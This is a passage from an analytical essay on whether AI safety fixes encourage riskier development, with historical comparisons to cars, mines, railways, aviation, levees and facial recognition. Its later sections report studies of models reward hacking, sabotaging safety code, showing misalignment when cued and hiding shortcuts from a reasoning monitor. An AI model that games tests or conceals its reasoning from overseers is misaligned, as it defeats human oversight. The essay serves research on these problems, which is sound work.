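| The lab wrongly believes the research worked | 4.75 | 17% |
| No outside research, but the lab bears a loss of 10,000 | 99 | 1% |

The lab cuts its spending almost in half, which cancels just under a third of the potential gain. The outside research still halves the risk, so crowding out reduces the benefit but doesn't reverse it.

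A false belief does more damage, because the lab cuts its spending and gets nothing in return. Trammell's developer also takes more risk when it overestimates how much safety work people have done. With k at 10 and S at 20, an overestimate by a factor of two leads it to choose a capability of 30 instead of 10, and the chance of survival drops from 61 to 22 per cent. Other things being equal, Trammell therefore prefers safety work whose benefits developers underestimate. One commenter suggested telling developers plainly when a technique has achieved less than they think.

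The last row of the table shows what happens when most of the harm falls on outsiders. If a disaster causes a total loss of 10,000 but the lab bears only 100 of it, the lab accepts ten times as much risk as it would if it bore the whole loss. Safety research would have to become 100 times as productive for the lab to choose a 1 per cent risk. Making the lab liable for the harm would have the same effect without new research, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed most people.

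Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a kind of developer that need not spend any of its safety gains on taking more risk. This developer is willing to sacrifice a certain amount of usefulness for safety, so a better technique gives it more safety for the same sacrifice. Redwood Research adds that a more capable developer may sacrifice even more usefulness, because further speed is worth less to it. But this description doesn't fit a company that acts mainly to satisfy regulators, employees or the public. Such a company chooses whatever satisfies them, which may do little for safety.

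### Is danger holding developers back?

A safety fix can lead a developer to take more risk only if danger was limiting what it did before. One commenter on Trammell's work doubted that anyone in AI was showing much restraint. The commenter argued that if companies go as fast as they can whatever the danger, safety work won't lead them to take more risk and is simply good. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought there was a good chance this would change as AI systems offered larger rewards and posed larger dangers.

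By 2026, Anthropic had begun to hold its strongest models back from the public until it had safeguards against misuse, so better safeguards could lead directly to the release of a more dangerous model. Companies did not delay releases in the same way over offensive posts or agents that overstep their instructions, so fixing those faults is less likely to make them release anything riskier. Customers can hold back too, as Nuro did when it refused to let coding agents run without approval. A fix then makes customers willing to take more risk, even if the developer's plans stay the same.

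A technical limit on capability keeps moving. In Trammell's example, when safety work is 40 and the developer can reach a capability of only 10, the chance of survival is 78 per cent. If progress raises that limit to 30, the developer goes to 30 and the chance falls to 47 per cent. Modeling Cooperation ignored this possibility in its own model, but noted that some risk compensation will occur if safety work helps researchers raise the limit. Agents that need less supervision may have this effect, because AI companies use them to build new models.

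Trammell advises making the systems that developers would deploy anyway much safer, without doing the same for the more powerful systems they are holding back. Many fixes to current products do this. A fix that works only on today's coding agents gives their developer little reason to release a more dangerous system, but it does nothing to prevent a catastrophe if the developer releases one anyway.

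## What happened when other technologies were made safer

Total harm is the amount of use multiplied by the harm per use, so a measure that halves the harm per use lowers the total only if use less than doubles. Models of risk compensation show that total harm could rise or fall, so the records of older technologies are a useful check. In several of the best-known cases, popular accounts exaggerate how badly the safety measure backfired.

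### Drivers on roads and racetracks

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made carmakers fit seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. To find out how many lives these rules had saved, Sam Peltzman asked a research assistant to estimate how many people would have died without them. The assistant could find no benefit, Peltzman recalls in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. The conclusion he stated most confidently in his 1975 study was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). Peltzman thought the new features protected people inside cars, but that drivers took more risks in response and killed more pedestrians and others outside.

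Peltzman's result depends on his estimate of how many people would have died without the rules, and other researchers reached different answers. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to several studies in which seat belts and federal standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the direct benefit of the safety devices seemed much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offset. Peltzman himself (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, described the evidence only as broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking.

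The longer record is also evidence against a full offset. According to US government figures, there were about 5.5 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 and 1.1 in 2019. Americans drove about three and a half times as far in 2019, yet annual deaths had fallen from about 51,000 to 36,000. Better roads, better emergency care and less drunk driving account for part of the decline, so the figures don't isolate the effect of safer cars.

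Anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, are a better example of risk compensation. They worked very well on test tracks. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, by the psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl, tested the prediction that the brakes would fail to reduce accidents in traffic because drivers would become less careful. A Munich taxi company randomly assigned drivers to cars with or without the brakes. The two groups had about the same number of crashes, though of different kinds. Gerald Wilde, whose theory of risk the trial was testing, later wrote that accidents fell when the company began charging drivers for part of the repairs.

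Drivers may have adjusted more to better brakes than to padded dashboards because they feel the effect of the brakes every day, but may never notice the dashboard unless they crash. Risk-taking is only one possible explanation for disappointing results. TRL, a British transport laboratory, found more accidents among women and older men whose cars had anti-lock brakes, and suggested that younger men might be strong enough to use them properly. A literature review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety centre, concluded that changes in behaviour sometimes offset safety measures, and that researchers had shown this for several measures.

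Racing drivers have much more to gain from speed. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the American stock car series, because national accident statistics are too coarse to show how individual drivers respond to safer cars. According to Jayski's *Study* (2007), they found that drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. Accidents increased but total injuries fell, so even in a sport that rewards speed, reckless driving offset only part of the safety gain. Econlib describes the same pattern with head and neck restraints, which nearly ended serious injuries while accidents per race increased.

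Formula One had a worse record in its early years. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Competition can therefore cancel out a safety gain entirely, though it doesn't always. NASCAR also limited what drivers could gain from risk. After a car tore into the spectator fence at Talladega in 1987, it made teams restrict the air supply to their engines at its fastest tracks. This slowed every car, so complying didn't put any team at a disadvantage.

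### The miner's lamp

Miners once worked by candlelight, and the flames could ignite firedamp, the methane that seeps out of coal. In 1815 Humphry Davy designed a lamp with wire gauze around the flame that let air through but kept the flame from spreading to the gas outside. John Buddle, the leading mining engineer in north-east England, tried it in his collieries and was delighted. *Sir Humphry Davy and the coal miners of the world* (Thomas, 2015) quotes a letter of June 1816 in which Buddle looked forward to the lamp benefiting the nation by prolonging the coal supply.

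Thirteen years later a committee of the House of Lords asked Buddle whether the lamp had reduced explosions. Buddle (1829), in *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, thought that it had. But he said that the average loss of life over 34 years, almost half of them with the lamp, had been "nearly about the same". He explained that owners were now working mines that they "could not have possibly worked without" the lamp. They had also reopened old collieries, some of which produced the best coal. Most of the extra profit went to the owners, although it was the miners who took the extra risk.

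Popular accounts often go further and say that the lamp increased deaths. Their main evidence comes from a House of Commons committee of 1835. The Victorian history *Coal Mines Inspection* reports the committee's figures as 447 recorded deaths in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after, an increase of 20 per cent. The book also says Buddle told the Lords that more lives had been lost since the lamp's introduction, but in the transcript of his evidence he says only that the loss was about the same.

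The committee admitted that it had failed to get accurate figures, and several counties sent none. Before about 1814, coroners did not usually hold inquests on miners, and colliery owners discouraged inquiries. Inquests then became much more common, so some of the apparent increase may be due to better record-keeping. The Pitt Rivers Museum notes that explosions had also been increasing since the late eighteenth century because miners were already digging deeper.

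Coal output also grew, from 10 million tons nationally in 1800 to 15 million in 1816, according to *Coal Mines Inspection*, and it kept rising. If output was more than 20 per cent higher in the second period than in the first, deaths per ton fell. James (2015), in *Safety Underground*, reports that miners' deaths per million tons in the north-eastern coalfield rose steeply until 1815, fell just as steeply, and then declined gradually, except in 1844, when an explosion at Haswell killed 95 men and boys. The lamp probably greatly reduced deaths per ton, while total deaths stayed level or rose somewhat.

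Some of those deaths happened because the lamp was less safe than people believed. Davy knew that a strong current of air could heat the gauze until it ignited the gas outside. The committee of 1835 regretted that his warnings had not reached more people. It had every known lamp tested, and only one design prevented explosions. Mine owners who rely on such a lamp instead of improving the ventilation cut back on one precaution because they overestimate another.

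Comparisons between mines can mislead in the opposite direction. In Hansard (1929), the record of debates in the British Parliament, a minister reported that explosions in 1927 had killed 64 people in mines that used safety lamps and eight in mines with naked lights. He warned that these figures gave a wrong impression, because the law allowed naked lights only where an explosion was very unlikely. Statistics on AI harms could mislead in the same way if a company puts its strongest safeguards on its most dangerous model.

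Better lamps and ventilation eventually did much more to make mines safer. Murray and Silvestre found in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* that Europe's coal output grew sevenfold in that half-century, while a miner's risk of dying in an accident fell by 50 to 75 per cent everywhere except Prussia. In France, about as many miners died each year around 1900 as in 1885, but the industry employed two-thirds more miners and produced nearly twice as much coal. Deaths from firedamp had fallen by three-quarters.

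### Brakes for heavier trains

Brakemen on American freight trains used to walk along the roofs of moving wagons to turn the brakes by hand, and other workers stepped between wagons to couple them. George Westinghouse's air brake, patented in 1869, let the driver brake the whole train. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 2012) describes how railways took much longer to adopt it for freight than for passengers. According to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, Westinghouse adapted the brake to long freight trains in about 1887, and railways began to install it, along with automatic couplers, because both devices raised productivity as well as safety. Congress made both compulsory in 1893.

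The figures Aldrich collected for train crews show what happened as the equipment spread. The second-to-last row is the total minus deaths from braking and coupling.

| Deaths per 1,000 US trainmen a year | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from wagons and blows from overhead obstructions while braking | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| Coupling | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Everything else | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| All causes | 6.45 | 7.35 |

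The new equipment reduced the deaths it was meant to prevent. Coupling deaths, which were 1.73 per 1,000 in 1889, fell by more than half in twelve years. But after 1895, other deaths rose by twice as much as braking and coupling deaths fell. Better brakes may have contributed to this rise by letting railways run faster and heavier trains, which do more damage in a collision.

The brake was probably not the main cause, though. The American economy was depressed in 1895 and booming in 1901, and Aldrich notes that work generally became more dangerous in booms. Trains were also getting heavier and faster long before they had air brakes. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (Federal Railroad Administration, 1993) describes bridges collapsing under trains in the years after the Civil War. A train travelling at 45 miles an hour needed about half a mile to stop with hand brakes, so the air brake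 partly made up for risks that railways were already taking.

*Death Rode the Rails* (Aldrich, 2010) reports that American railways killed nearly 12,000 people in 1907, when air brakes were common. This figure, too, can make the brake look like a failure, but it is a poor measure of the risk of a journey because traffic had grown enormously and the total includes passengers, workers and others, many of whom were walking on the tracks.

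Westinghouse did not think equipment was enough. In 1913, after a driver passed a stop signal and braked too late, he wrote to the *New York Times* to call for national standards and speed limits. According to The Westinghouse Legacy's *Brakes and Collisions*, he wanted limits that did not sacrifice safety to profit. A change in who paid for accidents also helped. Before 1908, a worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200, by Aldrich's estimate. A new liability law raised this to about $2,000, and the death rate among railway workers declined steadily after 1910.

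### How flying became safe

Aviation is the strongest example of safety improvements that increased use and eventually reduced total harm. In 1929 American airlines had about one fatal accident per million miles flown. At that rate, a flight across the continent had roughly a one in 400 chance of a fatal accident, and few people would have flown regularly. Radio navigation, instruments for flying in cloud, metal airframes and more reliable engines made a mass market possible.

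For several decades air traffic grew faster than the risk of flying fell, so total deaths increased. Airline accidents killed more than 2,000 people worldwide in 1972. Critics of present-day AI safety work could fairly say that early improvements in aviation led to more deaths for about forty years, although those improvements also gave hundreds of millions of people a useful service.

After that the risk fell faster than traffic grew. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger boarding a flight between 1968 and 1977 had a one in 350,000 chance of being killed. Between 2018 and 2022 the chance was one in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and 4.5 billion in 2019. At the average risk for each period, that would mean about 900 deaths in 1970 and 330 in 2019. If the risk had stayed at its 1968–1977 average, the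 2019 traffic would have meant almost 13,000 deaths.

Airlines could have offset some of this safety by taking more risks, but they had little reason to. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, and pilots die with their passengers. Flying faster than sound uses so much fuel that airliners today cruise at about the same speed as in the 1960s. Investigators also learned from almost every crash. Flight recorders preserved what had happened, and regulators could then require a fix on every aircraft, such as an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground.

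### Building behind levees

Flood defences are the closest parallel to the critics' fear that fixing small, frequent AI failures prepares the way for a large, rare one. Levees, the banks built along rivers to hold back water, stop ordinary floods, so people build homes on land they would once have avoided. When a flood overtops or breaks the levee, there is much more to destroy.

Suppose a river floods 100 houses on average once every ten years, and a new levee reduces this to once in 100 years.

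| Houses on the flood plain | Chance of a flood each year | Average houses flooded per year | Houses in one flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, no levee | 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 100, with a levee | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| 600, with a levee | 1% | 6 | 600 |
| 1,500, with a levee | 1% | 15 | 1,500 |

With 600 houses, the levee still reduces the average damage by 40 per cent, but a single disaster is six times as large. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the town can recover. With 1,500 houses, both the average damage and the damage from a single disaster are greater than before the levee was built.

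The levee also removes the experience of flooding that would make people careful. Without the levee, someone who lives there for 30 years has about a 4 per cent chance of never seeing a flood; with it, the chance is 74 per cent. Most residents then have decades of evidence that the land is safe, but they can learn almost nothing from it about a flood too large for the levee to hold back.

The geographer Gilbert White described the problem in the 1940s, and later researchers have measured it. In *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (2023), Ding and colleagues found that after levees were built, building on American flood plains accelerated about twice as much as in the surrounding counties. The levees may not have caused all the extra building, since governments tend to protect places that people already want to develop.

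In New Orleans, the extra building was part of the plan. After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, Congress approved a system of stronger defences. Raymond Burby, who studied hazard planning, found that the US Army Corps of Engineers had justified the cost mostly with future development, which made up 79 per cent of the expected benefits. Protection for existing property made up the other 21 per cent. When the defences failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, about 80 per cent of the city flooded, and roughly 1,000 people died in Louisiana.

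The Netherlands shows that the outcome can be much better. After a storm killed 1,836 people there in 1953, the government built far stronger sea defences, some meant to withstand a storm expected only once in 10,000 years. Millions of people live behind them, and the sea has not broken through since. In the earlier example, a town with fifteen times as many houses needs a levee that fails less than one-fifteenth as often to reduce the average damage. The Dutch achieved an improvement of this kind, but only after a disaster convinced them to pay for it, and their country survived that disaster.

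### More accurate facial recognition

Better facial recognition can do harm even when it never makes a mistake. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ identified people's gender from photographs. The photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. No program was wrong about more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but the worst was wrong about 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

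In a follow-up audit, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had improved.

| Errors on darker-skinned women | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |

Amazon, which the first audit had not included, still had an error rate of 31.4 per cent. This suggests that the companies in that audit would not all have fixed the fault at the same time without the publicity.

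Nabil Hassein, a Black software developer in New York, had objected to this goal in his 2017 essay *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*. He argued that police would use more accurate software against Black people, so he had no reason to help it recognise them. He wanted people to oppose the technology instead of improving it. On this view, an error that hides someone from surveillance protects them, and fixing it does harm.

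Later events only partly support him. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to American police. The companies' software had become more accurate, but evidence of bias had also helped campaigners turn public opinion against police use. Other suppliers kept selling to the police. By 2023 Clearview AI, which built a database from photographs on the internet, said it had run nearly a million searches for American police.

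Britain provides a clearer case of a fix that removed an obstacle. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its live facial recognition was biased by race or sex. The force stopped using it, then started again after the National Physical Laboratory tested the software in 2023 and found no statistically significant difference between groups at the recommended setting. British police scanned about 4.7 million faces with live cameras in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before.

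The bias had been a legible problem in Dai's sense, because judges could see it and the police waited until they had an answer. The objection to mass surveillance was as strong as before but had less legal force. *Gender Shades* did not cause this directly. The police used different software, which matches faces instead of guessing gender, and companies had strong commercial reasons to make matching more accurate. Police also use biased systems when nobody stops them. In 2025 the same laboratory found that, at some settings, a system for searching a national photograph database wrongly matched Black and Asian people far more often than white people.

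The error rate per scan has probably fallen, which matters a great deal to people like Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in 2020 because of a false match. There is no reliable count of such arrests to compare with the growth in scanning. The harm that concerned Hassein increases with both accuracy and use, so a lower error rate cannot offset it.

### What decided the outcome

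Safety improvements turned out best where people had little to gain from taking more risk. Drivers save only a few minutes by speeding, and airlines gain nothing by flying recklessly. But the safety lamp let mine owners reach valuable coal seams they couldn't reach before, and digging further offset much of the safety it added. AI companies are more like the mine owners, because a more capable model can be worth billions of dollars and the limit on what they can build keeps rising.

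Safety also depended on who bore the harm from accidents. Munich's taxi drivers became more careful when they had to help pay for repairs, and American railways became more careful when a worker's death cost them ten times as much. Pilots have a reason to be careful because a crash can kill them along with their passengers. AI developers have a reason to keep everyday faults rare because users who lose files can complain or change supplier. But developers would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, like the owners in Krueger's hypothetical billion-dollar gamble.

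People can learn a lot from frequent failures if they investigate them. Aviation became safer because engineers investigated each crash and found something specific to fix on thousands of other aircraft. AI companies can learn in the same way when a model deletes a folder or makes a false statement, and they can change the model for all its users at once. But residents behind a levee don't experience the small floods it prevents, so they can't learn from them. People who use a dependable AI agent may likewise have no experience of the rare case in which it fails badly.

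The everyday harms of present-day AI therefore resemble those of cars and aircraft, where the record suggests that safety fixes usually keep most of their benefit. But the situation would be more like that of a town behind a levee if those fixes lead people to hand over important work to systems that could still fail on a much larger scale.

AI differs from levees in two ways that make it look more dangerous. Revenue from a successful AI product funds more powerful models, whereas building a levee does not make the river rise. New Orleans could also rebuild with help from the rest of the country, while a loss of control over AI might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Every technology in this history had failures that people survived and studied, so the history cannot show how well an industry avoids a failure that nobody can study afterwards.

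A method that makes today's AI agents respect their users' limits might still work on a much stronger system, whereas a levee that holds back small floods is useless once a large one goes over it.

The other important difference is time. After aviation's first mass-market safety improvements, it took about forty years for total deaths to begin to fall. In European mining, it took most of the nineteenth century. Forecasters who expect AI to replace human researchers in 2027 leave about a year for the same process. Even if the total harm from AI would eventually fall as aviation deaths did, the most dangerous period could come while use is still growing faster than safety improves.

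## Do fixes for today's models carry over to stronger ones?

A safety fix that hastens dangerous AI can still lower the total risk if it also works on that AI. If the fix only makes a fault harder to see, developers have less time before dangerous AI arrives and are more confident than they should be.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a fix has to prevent about 1 per cent of catastrophes to make up for lost time. Suppose also that it would prevent 5 per cent if it carried over to stronger systems, and none if it didn't. It then lowers the expected risk if it has more than about a 20 per cent chance of carrying over. But if a fix that fails to carry over also hides warning signs, and so causes 2 per cent more catastrophes, the chance has to be above about 43 per cent.

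### Symptoms and causes

John Wentworth thinks popular fixes often do this kind of damage. In the comments on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he complained that RLHF makes hidden problems "actively worse".

An earlier essay by Wentworth, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, explains why hidden faults matter so much to him. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth argues that if this works for AI alignment, humanity probably survives, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where it fails. It fails if developers can't see what went wrong, so a fix that hides a visible fault makes an ordinary engineering problem much more dangerous.

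Wentworth says he doesn't worry much about false confidence, but another commenter on Dai's post does. That commenter compares work on visible problems to making people think they can steer when they can't, which makes them comfortable going faster.

In his 2023 essay, Christiano rejected the objection about false confidence. If a company ran into a fault that RLHF could fix, he expected it to use RLHF a little later or find a cruder patch. He thought it far too optimistic to expect superficial problems to force people to look for deep solutions. Microsoft's response to Sydney's threats supports his view, since the company limited conversations to five turns and did nothing about the cause.

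But cruder patches may hide less from developers. Limiting conversation length doesn't change the model, so developers can still study the fault. Training changes the model, so the fault may also disappear from the developers' own tests. Christiano's reply is therefore stronger against the worry about false confidence than against Wentworth's worry, although he also pointed out that researchers can keep versions of a model without RLHF.

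### When cheating spreads

The best evidence that fixing an everyday fault can prevent something worse is a November 2025 study of reward hacking by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks they knew were open to such cheating. One trick was to end a program early with a signal that made it look as if every test had passed.

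As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It co-operated with fictional criminals and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on a safety project's code, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to other kinds, which are often worse.

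Preventing the cheating stopped it from spreading to other misbehaviour. The researchers achieved much of the same effect by telling the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, according to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). MacDiarmid's team suggested that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, and that the instruction breaks this association. Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

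This result supports the case for work on present-day harms. Customers dislike a coding model that fakes its test results, so companies have a commercial reason to stop the faking, which may also remove a cause of sabotage. But the study shows only that a fix carried over to other behaviour by the same model, not that it would work on a much more capable one.

Ordinary safety training only partly fixed the cheating model. The Anthropic team applied RLHF using chat-style requests, and the misbehaviour disappeared from chat-style tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. Chat tests alone would have made the problem look solved. More varied safety training worked better, which suggests that the problem was more the narrow range of training situations than RLHF itself.

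### Faults that return with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove bad behaviour or confine it to certain situations. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on bad examples, such as code with undisclosed security holes. Then they asked the models eight open-ended questions on other subjects, such as how to make a quick buck. They repeated the questions with a cue that resembled the training, such as an instruction to format the answer like code.

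The three kinds of remedy tested were mixing good examples with the bad ones, training the model on good examples afterwards, and giving the bad behaviour an innocent explanation. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers.

| Training | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
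| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 examples of helpful chat | GPT-4o | Almost 0% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Almost 0% | 7.1% |

The model trained on fish recipes answered normally when the researchers asked how to make a quick buck, but sometimes gave harmful advice when they asked about doing so in the maritime industry. With a cue like this in the prompt, the models also praised extreme views and lied about subjects unrelated to their training.

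Developers would struggle to guess some of the cues that bring out the trained behavior. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to inoculate it. Most of the resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler without an instruction. They nearly always did with the original instruction, and some also did when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

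The remedies still helped a lot. After 10,000 examples of helpful chat, harmful answers were rare even with the cue. But at a rate of 0.4 per cent, a tester who knew the cue and used it in a hundred questions would have about a two in three chance of seeing no harmful answers, while a million such questions would produce roughly 4,000.

These were small experiments in which the models learned to imitate examples, so they do not directly test the reinforcement learning that Anthropic used. Dubiński and colleagues found that two features of Anthropic's method helped, so the way a developer applies a fix can matter as much as the choice of fix. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, the share of harmful answers to questions with the exact training instruction fell from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent. For DeepSeek-V3.1, examples that included written reasoning lowered the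 share from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent, though much of that drop remained when the researchers removed the reasoning.

The remedies worked less well on GPT-4.1, the newer of the two OpenAI models. After the teaching explanation, its rate when the cue was present was still 7.1 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o. Two models from one company are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison does not support the hope that the same fixes will work better as models improve.

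### Penalising what a model writes

Developers look for signs of cheating in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, terms related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

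If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

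A made-up example shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. A shortcut earns 1 point and an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, because honest attempts sometimes fail. The grader deducts 1 point for every shortcut it detects. It detects 90 per cent of the shortcuts the model mentions and 20 per cent of those the model doesn't.

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.1 |
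| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 0.8 |

Training then makes silent shortcuts more common. Honest work scores highest only if the grader detects more than 40 per cent of silent shortcuts, or if the penalty is above 2 points. A more capable model will probably find shortcuts that are harder to detect, so the same penalty that encourages honest work today could encourage concealment in a later model.

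Developers may also not know how far they can trust a model's written reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what its reasoning shows. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Researchers ran all these experiments in conditions they could create safely. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the conditions that matter most will be very different. He is thinking of AI that could found and run innovative companies for years without human help.

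Byrnes distinguishes reliability from robustness with the example of a car. Engineers might make a car 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track, but at high speed in cold rain it might work only 10 per cent of the time, or never. He thinks language models are much better at doing a specific thing in a specific situation than at coping with strange situations. As evidence, he points out that users can still trick every language model into ignoring its safeguards, despite years of effort to prevent this.

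Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticised people worried about extinction for neglecting the detailed specifications that other engineers write. Byrnes had worked at a firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and instruments for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test the parts in advance, but the complete system had to work the first time. They also knew exactly what each part should do, such as take a measurement every few milliseconds within a stated error.

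Byrnes argues that nobody can write a similar specification for an AI that runs a company, because much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. He expects a useful specification would have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, but he does not know how to write one or test whether an AI meets it.

One commenter replied to Byrnes that engineers could still make AI very reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting a particular kind of attack. The commenter argued that safer cars are worth having even though car engineers cannot solve every problem that cars cause in society. Byrnes answered that his objection did not depend on effects on society, since even a single car would fail if its makers had tested it only on the indoor track.

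Another possible reply is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can find and fix each new fault while it is still small. Byrnes compares this to fearing that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and so testing one a tenth as powerful, then one twice as powerful as that, and so on, though the early tests do not make the last one safe. But the comparison fits only dangers that give no warning at lower levels. Reward hacking appeared in models too weak to do much damage, and the Anthropic team could study how it spread. Gradual progress helps more with faults like that than with a model that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

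A third reply drew on how engineers build reliable computer systems from unreliable parts. A company could run many AI systems and have them check one another. If three copies of a model each make a serious mistake on 1 per cent of decisions, and the mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. But copies of one model share the same training and may respond to the same cues. If a tenth of each copy's mistakes occur in all three at once, the vote is wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time, four times as often. Systems with different training would probably share fewer faults.

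Fixes might also fail to carry over because AI designs change. One commenter thought today's language models were fairly easy to align by writing down how they should behave, but expected companies to use them to invent more efficient successors. Those successors might not reason in words, which would make methods that depend on reading a model's reasoning useless.

Byrnes wants more robustness, but he doubts that developers can get it without understanding their systems much better. Christiano is less sure that simple methods will fail so soon. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that most of the arguments against these methods apply only to AI above human level, and that nobody knows how far above. He thought it was an open question whether models would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple precautions. If he is right, today's fixes may at least carry over to the AI systems that he hopes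 will do the safety research.

### How to judge a particular fix

The most useful question about a fix is whether it changes the model's aims or only what graders see. Nobody can yet read a model's aims directly with much confidence, so researchers have to infer them from behaviour the fix did not train.

OpenAI, for example, trained Codex to leave a simulated user's edits alone. If the model learned from this to respect other people's work, it should also leave alone settings, databases and files of kinds that never appeared in training, even during long jobs with no user present, and whether or not the task looks like a test. If it is careful only when a user makes conflicting edits, it has learned little more than what earned the reward. Shumer's loss doesn't show which of these a model has learned, because a model can make a mistake in carrying out a command whatever it is trying to do.

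Some safeguards, such as auto mode in Claude Code and those on Fable 5, block harmful actions or answers without changing what the underlying model is trying to do. They need not hide anything from the developer, who can record what the model attempted. These safeguards carry over to stronger models if they can still detect harmful actions and answers. Auto mode blocked most of the plainly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, but a stronger model that was trying to do harm could make its commands look harmless.

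## Does the work make companies and governments more careful?

Work on present-day harms could lower later risk even if none of its fixes carried over to stronger models. Engineers who repair today's faults may gain influence inside their companies, and rules written for chatbots may later restrain dangerous systems. Critics expect the work to raise that risk, because people usually demand restraint after something has gone visibly wrong, and preventing small accidents may also prevent the alarm that would have slowed development.

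### What safety staff have won and lost

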